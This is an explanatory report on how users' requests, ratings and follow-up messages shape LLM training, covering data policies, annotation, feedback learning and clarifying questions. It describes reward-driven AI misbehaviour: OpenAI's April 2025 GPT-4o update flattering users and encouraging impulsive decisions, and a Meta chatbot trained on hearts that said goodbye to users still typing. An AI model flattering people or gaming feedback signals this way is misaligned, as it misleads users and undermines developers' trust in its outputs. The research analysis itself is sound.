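People's adapted behaviour can affect later models because developers use data from users in training. Developers use real requests as practice questions for a model, pay annotators to judge the answers, and reward the model for answers that users seem to like. They also consider users' reactions when deciding which version to release. Company policies and research papers document each of these practices, but seldom their scale.

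### Whose conversations developers can use

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out. By default, it doesn't train on what people type into its business products. A question may therefore reach the training data if it's typed into a personal account, but usually won't if it's typed into an employer's account.

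Anthropic's rule for personal accounts is similar. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that the company once trained on chats only if people turned a setting on. Since September 2025, its terms have let it train on them unless people turn the setting off.

Ratings give developers access to more conversations. If someone who has opted out of training gives a ChatGPT response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when a user rates a response, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on the feedback. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, people who have stopped Google from saving their chats still share the last 24 hours of chats when they submit feedback.

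Among people who have opted out, developers therefore hear mostly from those who felt strongly enough to press a feedback button. If one of them reads a generic list about moving, decides it's good enough for a chatbot and closes the window, developers get no data from that conversation.

These policies set out what data the companies may use, but not how much of it they do use. Google, for example, has human reviewers read "a subset of chats" but doesn't say how large the subset is. Public logs can't replace the missing figures, because WildChat, one such log, overrepresents heavy users.

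### Judges who see only the request

An annotator who sees only a request may choose a different answer than the user who wrote it would. A test by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. They collected 1,000 exchanges from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which a user had reacted badly to an answer. GPT-4o-mini then wrote two new answers to each original request, one from the request alone and one using the user's complaint as well. A reward model picked the better of the two.

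The reward model preferred the answer that took the complaint into account 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 19% of the time when its input was just the original request. The answers were identical in both cases. A reply about caring for a sick father makes sense in a conversation that includes "ok but my dad is sick", but looks like a poor answer to "pros cons moving cities" alone.

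Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing how a hidden want distorts a preference label. It still falls short because a complaint may add a new requirement instead of revealing an old one. At 48%, using the complaint also gave no advantage, even when the judge could see it.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such results make feedback look less useful than it is. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests and introduced errors, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. They then had two models try to improve the answers, with and without simulated user feedback. The larger model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without it, while the smaller one fixed 78% and 43%.

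They also tested 1,000 real complaints. With the complaint, the larger model resolved the problem 89% of the time, compared with 70% without it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53%. But a third AI model, acting as a judge, often didn't choose the better answer. When only the answer written with the complaint had solved the user's problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

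The results for real complaints are less reliable than those for deliberate errors. Another AI model decided whether each problem had been solved, and its agreement with a human was 0.24 for real complaints and 0.81 for deliberate errors, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even in the tests with deliberate errors, the judge chose the only correct answer 55% of the time for the larger model.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A complaint can contain information that a model couldn't have worked out, such as that the person asking about cities has a sick parent. A judge who isn't told this can't work it out either, however expert, and may not recognise its value. The deliberate errors, however, were factual or logical mistakes, which a sufficiently expert judge could find by reading the answer.

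### Thumbs-ups and the over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

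OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, for qualities such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

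Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the A/B results. It later called this the wrong decision. Ratings can shape a model even if the developer never trains on them, because the developer can use them to choose which version to release.

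The episode shows that user ratings can change a widely used model. It's unclear how much of the change came from ratings, because the update also altered how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that tested the changes separately.

The episode also doesn't show that people had adapted their ratings to a machine. Someone who enjoys flattery from ChatGPT may enjoy it just as much from a friend. To tell, a researcher would need to have the same people rate the same replies twice, presented once as a chatbot's and once as a person's.

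OpenAI also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. People may previously have thought a chatbot couldn't handle such questions, or the increase may have come from new users with different needs. OpenAI admits that this use had not been a primary focus.

### What Meta's model learned from hearts

Meta has published a more detailed experiment on user reactions, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It used the hearts that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. People give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. The researchers collected a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one.

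They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness, based on annotators' comparisons, and for safety. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
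| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at about 28 more hearts for every 100,000 replies. The 9.7% increase is less certain than the reported p-value (0.034) indicates, because the test treats prompts as independent even though one person may send many of them and give many hearts.

People often use a heart to end a conversation pleasantly, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version of the model with the strongest heart reward learned to produce such endings even when the conversation wasn't over, and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

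Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many questions at the end of their replies. Many of these were probably routine offers of more help, so losing them may not matter much. But in one example, the ordinary model ended its reply to an unhappy user with "What's on your mind?" The reply that the reward model scored higher dropped that question and offered a list of resources. A question like that could prompt someone who had asked for a general list to mention their father.

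Han and colleagues also found that the predicted rate of hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate across ten earlier models. They propose using the prediction, alongside other checks, to block the release of models that users would like less. Hearts could then influence models that were never trained on them.

The experiment can't distinguish users adapting to the chatbot from users simply liking a reply. Using a heart to say goodbye looks more like a habit from conversations with people than a response to a machine. But the experiment does show that reactions to one reply in a thousand can change a chatbot's manner, because the reward model applies what it learned from those few replies to all the others.

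### When people thank a machine that has failed

Politeness can mislead a system that learns from users' reactions. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models did tasks for simulated users each day. A separate model used the users' reactions to pick out the attempts that seemed to have pleased them, and the small models trained on those attempts each night.

In one experiment, the models shopped online for users who sometimes gave up politely. On the first night, three of the five models trained on one to three failures that had ended in warm thanks. The next day those three scored between 0 and 3 out of 100 and never recovered, while the other two reached 55 and 57 after two weeks. In a customer-service experiment, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed the task. The system interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the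 examples it learned from were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for.

These models were much smaller than current ones, and in the shopping experiment Kongsilp designed the users' politeness. A large model trained on many people's reactions is unlikely to collapse because of three misplaced thank-yous. The second experiment shows a more general problem: people can't report a failure they haven't noticed.

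Adaptation might even help here. Zhang and Yu found that customers were less polite to chatbots than to human agents. If people also stop thanking chatbots for failed attempts, their reactions will be easier to interpret.

### Learning from what people type next

Far more people send another message than press a heart, so developers could learn a lot from follow-up messages. To see how many contain feedback, Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of these messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. In the 34 conversations from WildChat, about 90% of them contained feedback.

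The LMSYS figures are probably too high, because those conversations came from an earlier study that had selected for feedback. The WildChat sample was random but very small. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify messages across WildChat and reported a much lower figure. New requests made up 55% of follow-up messages. Another 36% repeated the earlier request with feedback, 7% repeated it without feedback, and under 2% were praise.

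The definition of feedback matters too. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request as negative feedback, reasoning that the first answer must have fallen short. But someone who replaces "pros cons moving cities" with a full question about their father may have had no complaint about the list and simply realised they could ask for more. Jin and colleagues class a substantial reformulation as a new request, so they might not count the same message as feedback.

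Praise is rare and can be misleading. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and Liu and colleagues found that many came from people trying to get round a model's refusals. But in WildChat, praise tended to follow clear, demanding requests, so it may be a better guide there.

#### Does training on follow-ups help?

Liu and colleagues tried several ways of training on this feedback, with mixed results. One method rewarded answers that drew praise and penalised those that drew complaints. They used it to train a small model, Vicuna, on WildChat data. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, barely changed (from 6.09 to 6.15 out of 10), while its score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, fell from 26.0 to 24.3.

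Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers that had drawn complaints, and trained Vicuna to imitate the new versions. Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench when GPT-4o-mini used the complaints in its rewriting, and 6.38 when GPT-4o-mini ignored them. But on WildBench, using the complaints lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that people already state exactly what they want in WildBench's requests, so a model that has learned to infer unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

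If that's right, training a model to look beyond the words helps people who have left something out, but may make its answers worse for people who have written exactly what they mean. The harm may be smaller than the benchmarks suggest, because their judges see only the written request.

Jin and colleagues report larger gains from a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In one version, a model rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up message and is then trained to prefer the rewrite. In the other, a model summarises a user's past conversations as a "persona", and a reward model uses it to choose among 64 possible answers.

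OpenAI's o3 model judged each model's answers against ChatGPT's original answers to WildChat users. It chose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers 32.5% of the time before this training, 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the users' follow-up messages, and 52.0% after training on rewrites that used them. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewriting the answers, and about six points came from what users had said. In a small study, ten human judges preferred the answers from each version of RLHI to the original model's more than 70% of the time.

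Personas inferred from people's conversations with AI may preserve their adaptations to it. Based on the conversations of 5,000 WildChat users, a language model classified 84.5% as preferring a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual, humorous one. Some of those in the formal group may like formal answers from anyone. Others may have asked only formal questions because they thought chatbots were for that, and a system that relies on their personas would keep giving them formal answers.

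Jin and colleagues expect behaviour to change again as people learn how their messages are used. They suggest that users who know a model learns from written feedback will give more of it. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues supports that prediction but also suggests that some people will use feedback to steer the model.

#### What the filters remove

Developers discard much of this feedback because it is noisy. Jin and colleagues' gain from rewrites was only about a tenth as large without a quality filter. But a filter can also remove the messages in which people finally say what they want.

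Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept a complaint only if it should apply to everyone who asks the same question. An AI model judged that 47.9% of complaints met this test. As an example of a complaint to remove, they describe someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Removing it makes sense for a model that serves everybody, since most people who ask for pasta aren't vegan. The filter would also remove "ok but my dad is sick", because that complaint also depends on the user's own situation.

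*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from the logs of the shopping site JD.com. The system learns from purchases and from comments in which shoppers criticise or refine its suggestions. It ignores cases where the shopper changes the subject or gives up, because these reveal little about the quality of a recommendation. The shopper may have been called away, or may have decided that the system couldn't help with what they needed.

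### Training on one group's requests and serving another's

Even if a developer interprets today's requests correctly, users may send different ones after release. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested how much this mismatch hurts performance, using English requests from WildChat. They fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 sets of requests and answers, then tested the resulting 81 models in 192 situations where the new requests came from a later period, another group of users or another region.

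In each test, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those of a model trained on requests that matched the new ones, and judged which were better. On average, the mismatched model lost 73% of these comparisons. That figure measures how often its answers were judged worse, not how much worse they were, so a model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every time.

| What differed | Contests lost | Contests won | Similarity of requests |
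|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | .54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | .61 |
| Region | 88% | 1% | .05 |

The last column gives MAUVE scores, where values near 1 mean that two sets of texts are very similar. Random samples of WildChat requests scored .96 against each other.

Judged by contests lost, differences between user groups and regions mattered much more than differences over time. But the similarity scores show that requests differed less between user groups than between periods. Seegmiller and Preum defined these groups by when people first used WildChat and how many requests they sent per day. It's surprising that such a small difference in requests went with such a lopsided result in the contests.

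The study's design may partly explain this. In the comparisons over time, both models were trained on requests from overlapping periods, which would make them more alike, whereas the groups and regions had separate training data. Heavy users also reused templates, so the training data from their requests may have contained near copies of the test questions, even though the researchers excluded the questions themselves.

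WildChat's requests changed considerably between April 2023 and May 2024, and later ones tended to be longer and more precise. Yet the loss rate of models trained on older requests was only seven percentage points higher than their win rate, so a year's change in how people wrote and what they asked for did them limited damage. But GPT-4o judged the answers by the written request, so the test couldn't detect when people had asked for less than they wanted.

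### Can a mistaken belief lock itself in?

When users and a model learn from each other, users can mistake their own beliefs, repeated by the model, for independent confirmation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how this could trap everyone in a false belief. In the paper's setup, each user makes noisy observations of some fact and tells an AI what they believe. The AI combines the users' beliefs and reports the result back to them, and they treat it as new evidence without realising that it partly consists of their own views.

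Whether the group reaches the truth depends on this product:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means taking a belief at face value, and 0 means ignoring it.

Suppose each of 100 users has one unit of evidence, and both kinds of trust are 0.2. The AI counts a fifth of each user's unit, which makes 20 units. Each user then counts a fifth of those 20 units as new evidence, so one unit of old evidence comes back as four, and the next round multiplies it by four again. New observations arrive only at a steady rate, so they soon make no difference. If both kinds of trust were 0.05, each unit would come back as a quarter of a unit, and the recycled evidence would shrink towards zero.

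Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's belief is certain to settle on the truth eventually if the product is 1 or less, and has no chance of doing so if it is above 1. With 100 users, two trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in. But having millions of users doesn't necessarily put a chatbot's product above 1, because people may trust a report less when it reflects a larger crowd. People can also check facts elsewhere, and models learn from sources other than their users.

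The researchers also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model that held opinions on topics from Reddit. The copies' opinions converged over 200 rounds of consulting an "authority" that had secretly learned from them. This is weak evidence about people, since the researchers told each copy how much to trust the authority.

Qiu and colleagues report that the range of ideas in real users' WildChat messages dropped suddenly after releases of new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it rose. They consider the drops consistent with a feedback loop. A new model may also attract new users, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that newcomers caused most of the overall change among Copilot users.

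The theory concerns beliefs about the world, but people's beliefs about a chatbot could get stuck in a similar way. If a chatbot stays poor at advice because few people ask it for any, the belief that it gives poor advice is true, so checking that belief wouldn't change anyone's mind. To discover that the lack of requests was the problem, people would have to use a system that had learned from different requests.

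### How large could the effect be?

None of these studies measures how much substitution there is in preference data, because their datasets begin with the request. We can still work out some limits.

The share of training requests that misstate what users want depends on how many of the requests come from users. If users ask for something other than what they want in a share s of their requests, and a share u of the training requests come from users, then s × u of the training requests have this error. In the last step of training InstructGPT, every request came from customers, so u was 1 and the share was s. Requests written by annotators reduce u, but annotators may also write only what they expect a model to handle.

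We can't measure s from the logs, but comparing systems gives some idea of how much it might change. For example, people specified the quality or type of publication more often on the research assistant Asta than on an ordinary academic search engine. If the whole gap came from people holding back on the search engine, about eight in 100 requests there left out that detail for this reason. The value of s could be higher, because people may hold back other things on both systems.

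An annotator's choice goes wrong for this reason only if the request hides what the user wants and the user would have preferred the other answer. The share of comparisons that mislead in this way therefore can't exceed the share of substituted requests. If 10% of requests were substitutions, and knowing what the user really wanted would reverse the choice in half of those cases, 5% of comparisons would mislead the reward model.

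That is well below the 27% of comparisons on which InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with one another. But much of that disagreement may cancel out as developers collect more comparisons, whereas errors from substitution push in the same direction. These errors may also be concentrated in personal questions, where the share could be far above 10%.

For ratings, the best available upper limit on the effect of adaptation is the total effect of training on them. In Meta's strongest version, hearts made up 23% of the total weight (0.3 out of 1.3), and helpfulness scores fell by 16%. Unless different influences on how people gave hearts cancelled each other out, adaptation caused at most the changes Meta observed, and possibly none of them.

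Changes in how often people react are easier to misread. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, what people heard about the algorithm nearly doubled their use of likes and dislikes, a much bigger difference than Meta's 28% increase in hearts. Meta's comparison avoided this problem because users were assigned at random, so users of all three versions presumably had similar beliefs about what a heart does. A company that compared its ratings before and after announcing that ratings train the model could not assume that users' beliefs had stayed the same.

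Follow-up messages can reduce the error, but only when people say what was missing and the developer keeps the message. A developer using Don-Yehiya and colleagues' rule would keep about half of all complaints, but probably a smaller share of messages that reveal a hidden want, since these often concern one person's circumstances. If someone stops before mentioning their father, the developer has no such message to keep.

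## What can be done about it?

A chatbot can get the missing message about the father by asking for it. If it responds to "pros cons moving cities" by asking what is prompting the move, the person has a reason to mention him, and the developer has a record of what the person wanted.

### Asking before answering

To write a good prompt, people need some idea of how a language model will interpret it. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) proposed having the model interview people instead. In the paper's example, someone who says they enjoy reading about tennis might follow professional tournaments or want a better serve, and the model could find out which by asking one question.

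They tested the idea with 388 people on three topics: which articles people would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. In some groups, people spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up cases for them to judge. In others, people wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge a new set of cases, which the person also judged.

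GPT-4's questions often led to better predictions than the paragraphs or labelled examples did. Participants also found the questions less effort to answer, and said they raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. Because participants judged the new cases themselves, the researchers had an independent record of what each person wanted, which chat logs lack. But the researchers chose the topics, so nobody could ask about something easier instead. The experiments show that questions draw out details people omit, but they don't test whether questions undo this kind of substitution.

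Questions also take up people's time. Li and colleagues express the trade-off as a total that the designer tries to keep small:

α × (cost to the person) + β × (mismatch)

The cost is the person's time and mental effort. The mismatch is how far the model's decisions differ from the ones the person would have made. The weights α and β set how much the cost and the mismatch each matter.

In the invented example of 100 people thinking of moving, 90 asked for facts, but 30 of those 90 wanted advice. Suppose the chatbot first asks all 90, "Would you like facts about the cities, or help deciding whether to go?" If 24 of the 30 choose advice and the other 60 confirm they want facts, the number of these 90 who get what they want rises from 60 to 84.

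That takes 90 extra turns, or 3.75 for each of the 24 people it helps. The question is worth asking if getting advice matters more to each of them than the bother of about four turns, which seems likely when a parent is ill. If only 25% of those who wanted advice had asked for facts, the chatbot would question 70 people to help eight, or nearly nine extra turns for each person helped.

The answers would also help the developer, who would have a record of 34 people wanting advice instead of 10, much closer to the true 40. To estimate how common substitution is, the developer could ask the question of only a random tenth of users.

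The wording of the question matters. People who want facts and people who want advice could give the same answer to "Which cities are you comparing?" The question in the example works better because it tells people that advice is available, which they had doubted. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a test of how well models clarify requests, measures how often a model asks questions that don't help to separate the things a person might mean, and how often it fails to stop asking and commit to an answer.

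Developers can train models to ask better questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training brought an assistant's results closer to the target in an image-based task. The trained assistant also used about 1,420 fewer tokens (pieces of words) per round than the untrained one, after adjusting for the number of questions and the image. It wrote slightly more to the user but reasoned much less beforehand. Good questions therefore don't have to take more computing, though people still have to answer them.

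A model that asks for clarification also has to use the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, when given ambiguous questions, correctly chose whether to ask for clarification 72–80% of the time, depending on its training. But even when it chose correctly, its final answer was right only 20–27% of the time, compared with 38–40% for clear questions. Stronger models may do better, but a developer who checks only whether a model asks would miss this problem.

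Developers can also weaken a model's habit of asking questions by accident, as Meta did when it trained its chatbot to earn hearts.

### Letting the machine learn the person's language

When people change only how they word a request, a system that can learn their wording doesn't need to ask what they want. In *Learning Language Games through Interaction*, Wang, Liang and Manning (2016) tested an extreme case in which the program started with no knowledge of any human language. They paid 100 people to teach it while playing a game with stacks of coloured blocks.

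Only the player could see how the stacks of blocks should end up. The player typed an instruction such as "remove red", and the program produced a ranked list of possible results. The player scrolled down to the intended result and selected it. The blocks then moved, and the program updated its estimates of what the words meant.

The game had 50 tasks. Seventy-eight players taught the program a language, and on average they found the result they wanted about seven places down the list. The other 22 typed things like "how are you" and got through mostly by scrolling, about 22 places on average. Most players taught the program English, but one used Polish and five invented their own languages.

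The players' language changed as well. One began with "Remove the red ones" and later typed "Remove red." Another used "the" in each of their first 20 instructions and in none of their last 75. Some dropped synonyms, for example using only "remove" after starting with both "remove" and "discard", and some became more precise. Wang and colleagues relate this to accommodation theory, since the players were adjusting to a partner that was also adjusting to them.

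The program learned some ways of speaking much more easily than others. Players who described the finished stacks ("red orange red") instead of naming an action did poorly, because the program could only add and remove blocks. Three players had to scroll a lot because they left out the spaces between words, which the program needed to tell the words apart. Even a program that starts with no language can put pressure on people to adapt.

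Wang and colleagues also built a version of the program that accounted for how players choose their words. After learning "remove red", the basic program tended to interpret "remove cyan" as another instruction to remove red blocks, because both contain "remove". The improved version assumed that a player who wanted to remove red blocks would probably have typed "remove red" again. In a worked example, this lowered the probability of the red interpretation from 60% to 24% and raised that of the cyan one from 20% to 38%.

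For the ten most successful players, this reasoning raised the share of instructions the program got right on its first guess from 48.6% to 52.8%. Across all 100 players, the share rose only from 33.3% to 33.8%, and the reasoning could make results worse for players who used words inconsistently. Milli and Dragan's robot had a similar problem when it wrongly assumed that people were teaching.

This approach helps with rewording, as does Zhang and Yu's training on mixed styles. We can't tell from the game whether the approach also helps with substitution, because the researchers gave every player a goal that the program could reach. But the list of results might help with that too, because it showed players some of what the program could do. A chatbot that offered to list pros and cons or to help with the decision would let people see that they could have either.

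### Changing how people give feedback

Developers can also change how they collect comparisons. In the driving game used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, each move subtracts one point, each coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. People can compare two short drives by the total points in each, or by *regret*, which is how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones.

These two rules can favour different drives. The researchers compare this to a lottery, where winning is better than losing, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way. To infer people's values from their choices, a developer has to assume that people follow a particular rule, and may infer the wrong values if they follow another.

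Researchers usually respond by looking for a rule that describes people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to get people to follow the rule the developer had assumed. They taught everyone how many points each thing was worth, so they knew which values an algorithm should recover, and tried three interventions:

- **Showing the numbers.** People saw either the points or the regret for each drive, without any instruction to use them. Each group had about 40 people.
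- **Training.** People learned to calculate points or regret, practised with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs of drives. Each group had ten people.
- **Rewording the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for points) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). Each group had nine people.

The researchers compared each group with people who received no intervention. They also trained an algorithm on the choices and checked how often the values it learned led to nearly perfect driving.

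| Intervention | Intended rule | Did choices fit the rule better? | Did the learned values lead to better driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Points | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
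| Rewording the question | Points | Slightly | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | No significant change | Yes |

Showing the numbers worked, but a developer could do this only if they already knew the values they were trying to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore treat it as a proof of concept and the other two interventions as practical options.

Training would be most useful if people could learn a rule once and apply it to many tasks. To test this, the researchers trained people on the driving game and then had them compare flights in a spaceship game that used different point values. People trained to add up points still did so in the new game, but those trained to use regret followed that rule no more closely than untrained people did.

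The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people. The regret group reported more trouble focusing than the points group. Untrained people's choices were already fairly close to the regret rule, so there was also less room for improvement. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it.

How well people followed a rule didn't always match how well the algorithm learned the right values. In the original game, people trained to add up points followed the rule, but the algorithm learned worse values from their choices, which the researchers attribute to a known difficulty in recovering values under the points rule. In the spaceship game, training people in regret improved the learned values but didn't measurably change how well people followed the rule. The researchers judged the driving results by eye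 from graphs, and most of the groups were tiny, so these mismatches may partly be noise.

Rewording the question is the easiest intervention, but it can have unintended effects. In a version of the driving game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider both the points in each drive and how good the vehicle's final position was, but the question moved people's choices significantly towards regret instead.

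#### Does this make people conform to the algorithm?

One objection is that these interventions ask people to adapt to a machine, which is how the problem arose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the interventions change only how people express their preferences, not their underlying values. This reply is reasonable for the driving game, where the researchers had fixed the value of every coin and move.

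Teaching people a rule also has an advantage over leaving them to guess what a chatbot can do. The developer knows the rule and can allow for it, but doesn't know what people have guessed.

The reply is weaker when the rule leaves out something people care about. Suppose a developer trained annotators to choose whichever answer best matches the words of the request. They would choose the list of pros and cons more consistently, but they would still be wrong about the person with the ailing parent. Outside an experiment, the developer has no table of correct values to reveal the mistake.

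A developer could instead ask annotators which answer would be more useful to the range of people who might have typed those four words. Users might give more informative feedback if the chatbot asked whether they got what they came for, as well as whether the answer was good. These suggestions are untested because the experiments were about driving, and the tunnel result is a reason to test the wording first. Different wording also wouldn't stop people from steering an algorithm on purpose. Cen and colleagues propose a trustworthy design to address that problem.

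### Treating a request as evidence of a want

Even with better questions and feedback, a chatbot has to decide how literally to take a request. OpenAI addresses this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, explains that models increasingly need to go beyond specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it.

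This treats a request as evidence of what someone wants, as in the calculation with Bayes' rule. A model can use other evidence too. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. If someone had told the chatbot about their father's illness last week, it could take that into account when they typed "pros cons moving cities".

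The danger is that a model will override what people asked for. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes OpenAI on this mistake and the opposite one. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in situations its users didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. OpenAI gives the example of an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't act as though the person has already changed their mind.

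Guessing is risky because evidence that substitution is common doesn't show who is doing it. A chatbot that treated everyone who asked for facts about moving as if they really wanted advice would be wrong about 60 of the 90 people. Guessing can also make a clear request worse, as GPT-4 often did when it rewrote people's image prompts.

A correct guess can be unwelcome too. For privacy reasons, someone may have left their father out of the request and may not want a chatbot to bring him up because of a conversation last week. According to Mowshowitz, the new guidance is that models should not generalise too much from context, override the details of a request or give away private information.

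It is also unclear whose standard a model should use when it looks beyond a request. In their review of alignment goals, Shen and colleagues point out that people's intentions can be misinformed. Serving what people would want if they were better informed avoids that problem, but then somebody has to correct the preferences people express, and the result depends partly on who does it. The case is easier when a person asks for facts because they think a chatbot can't advise them. The chatbot can tell them that it can give advice, and let them choose.

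The chatbot can do this without delaying the answer by giving the list of pros and cons and then offering to help with the decision. The 60 people who wanted facts have one extra sentence to read, and the 30 who wanted advice learn that they can ask for it. This burdens users less than asking all 90 a question first, though people may ignore an offer that appears at the end of every reply. Mowshowitz says the Spec similarly recommends covering the likely meanings of an ambiguous request where possible and seeking clarification when needed.

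Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases. A four-word request from someone who may have a sick parent is one such case.

Publishing a policy doesn't ensure that models follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new ways to train them on its values. The training data could hinder this, because annotators who see only the four-word request may regard an offer to help with the decision as padding.
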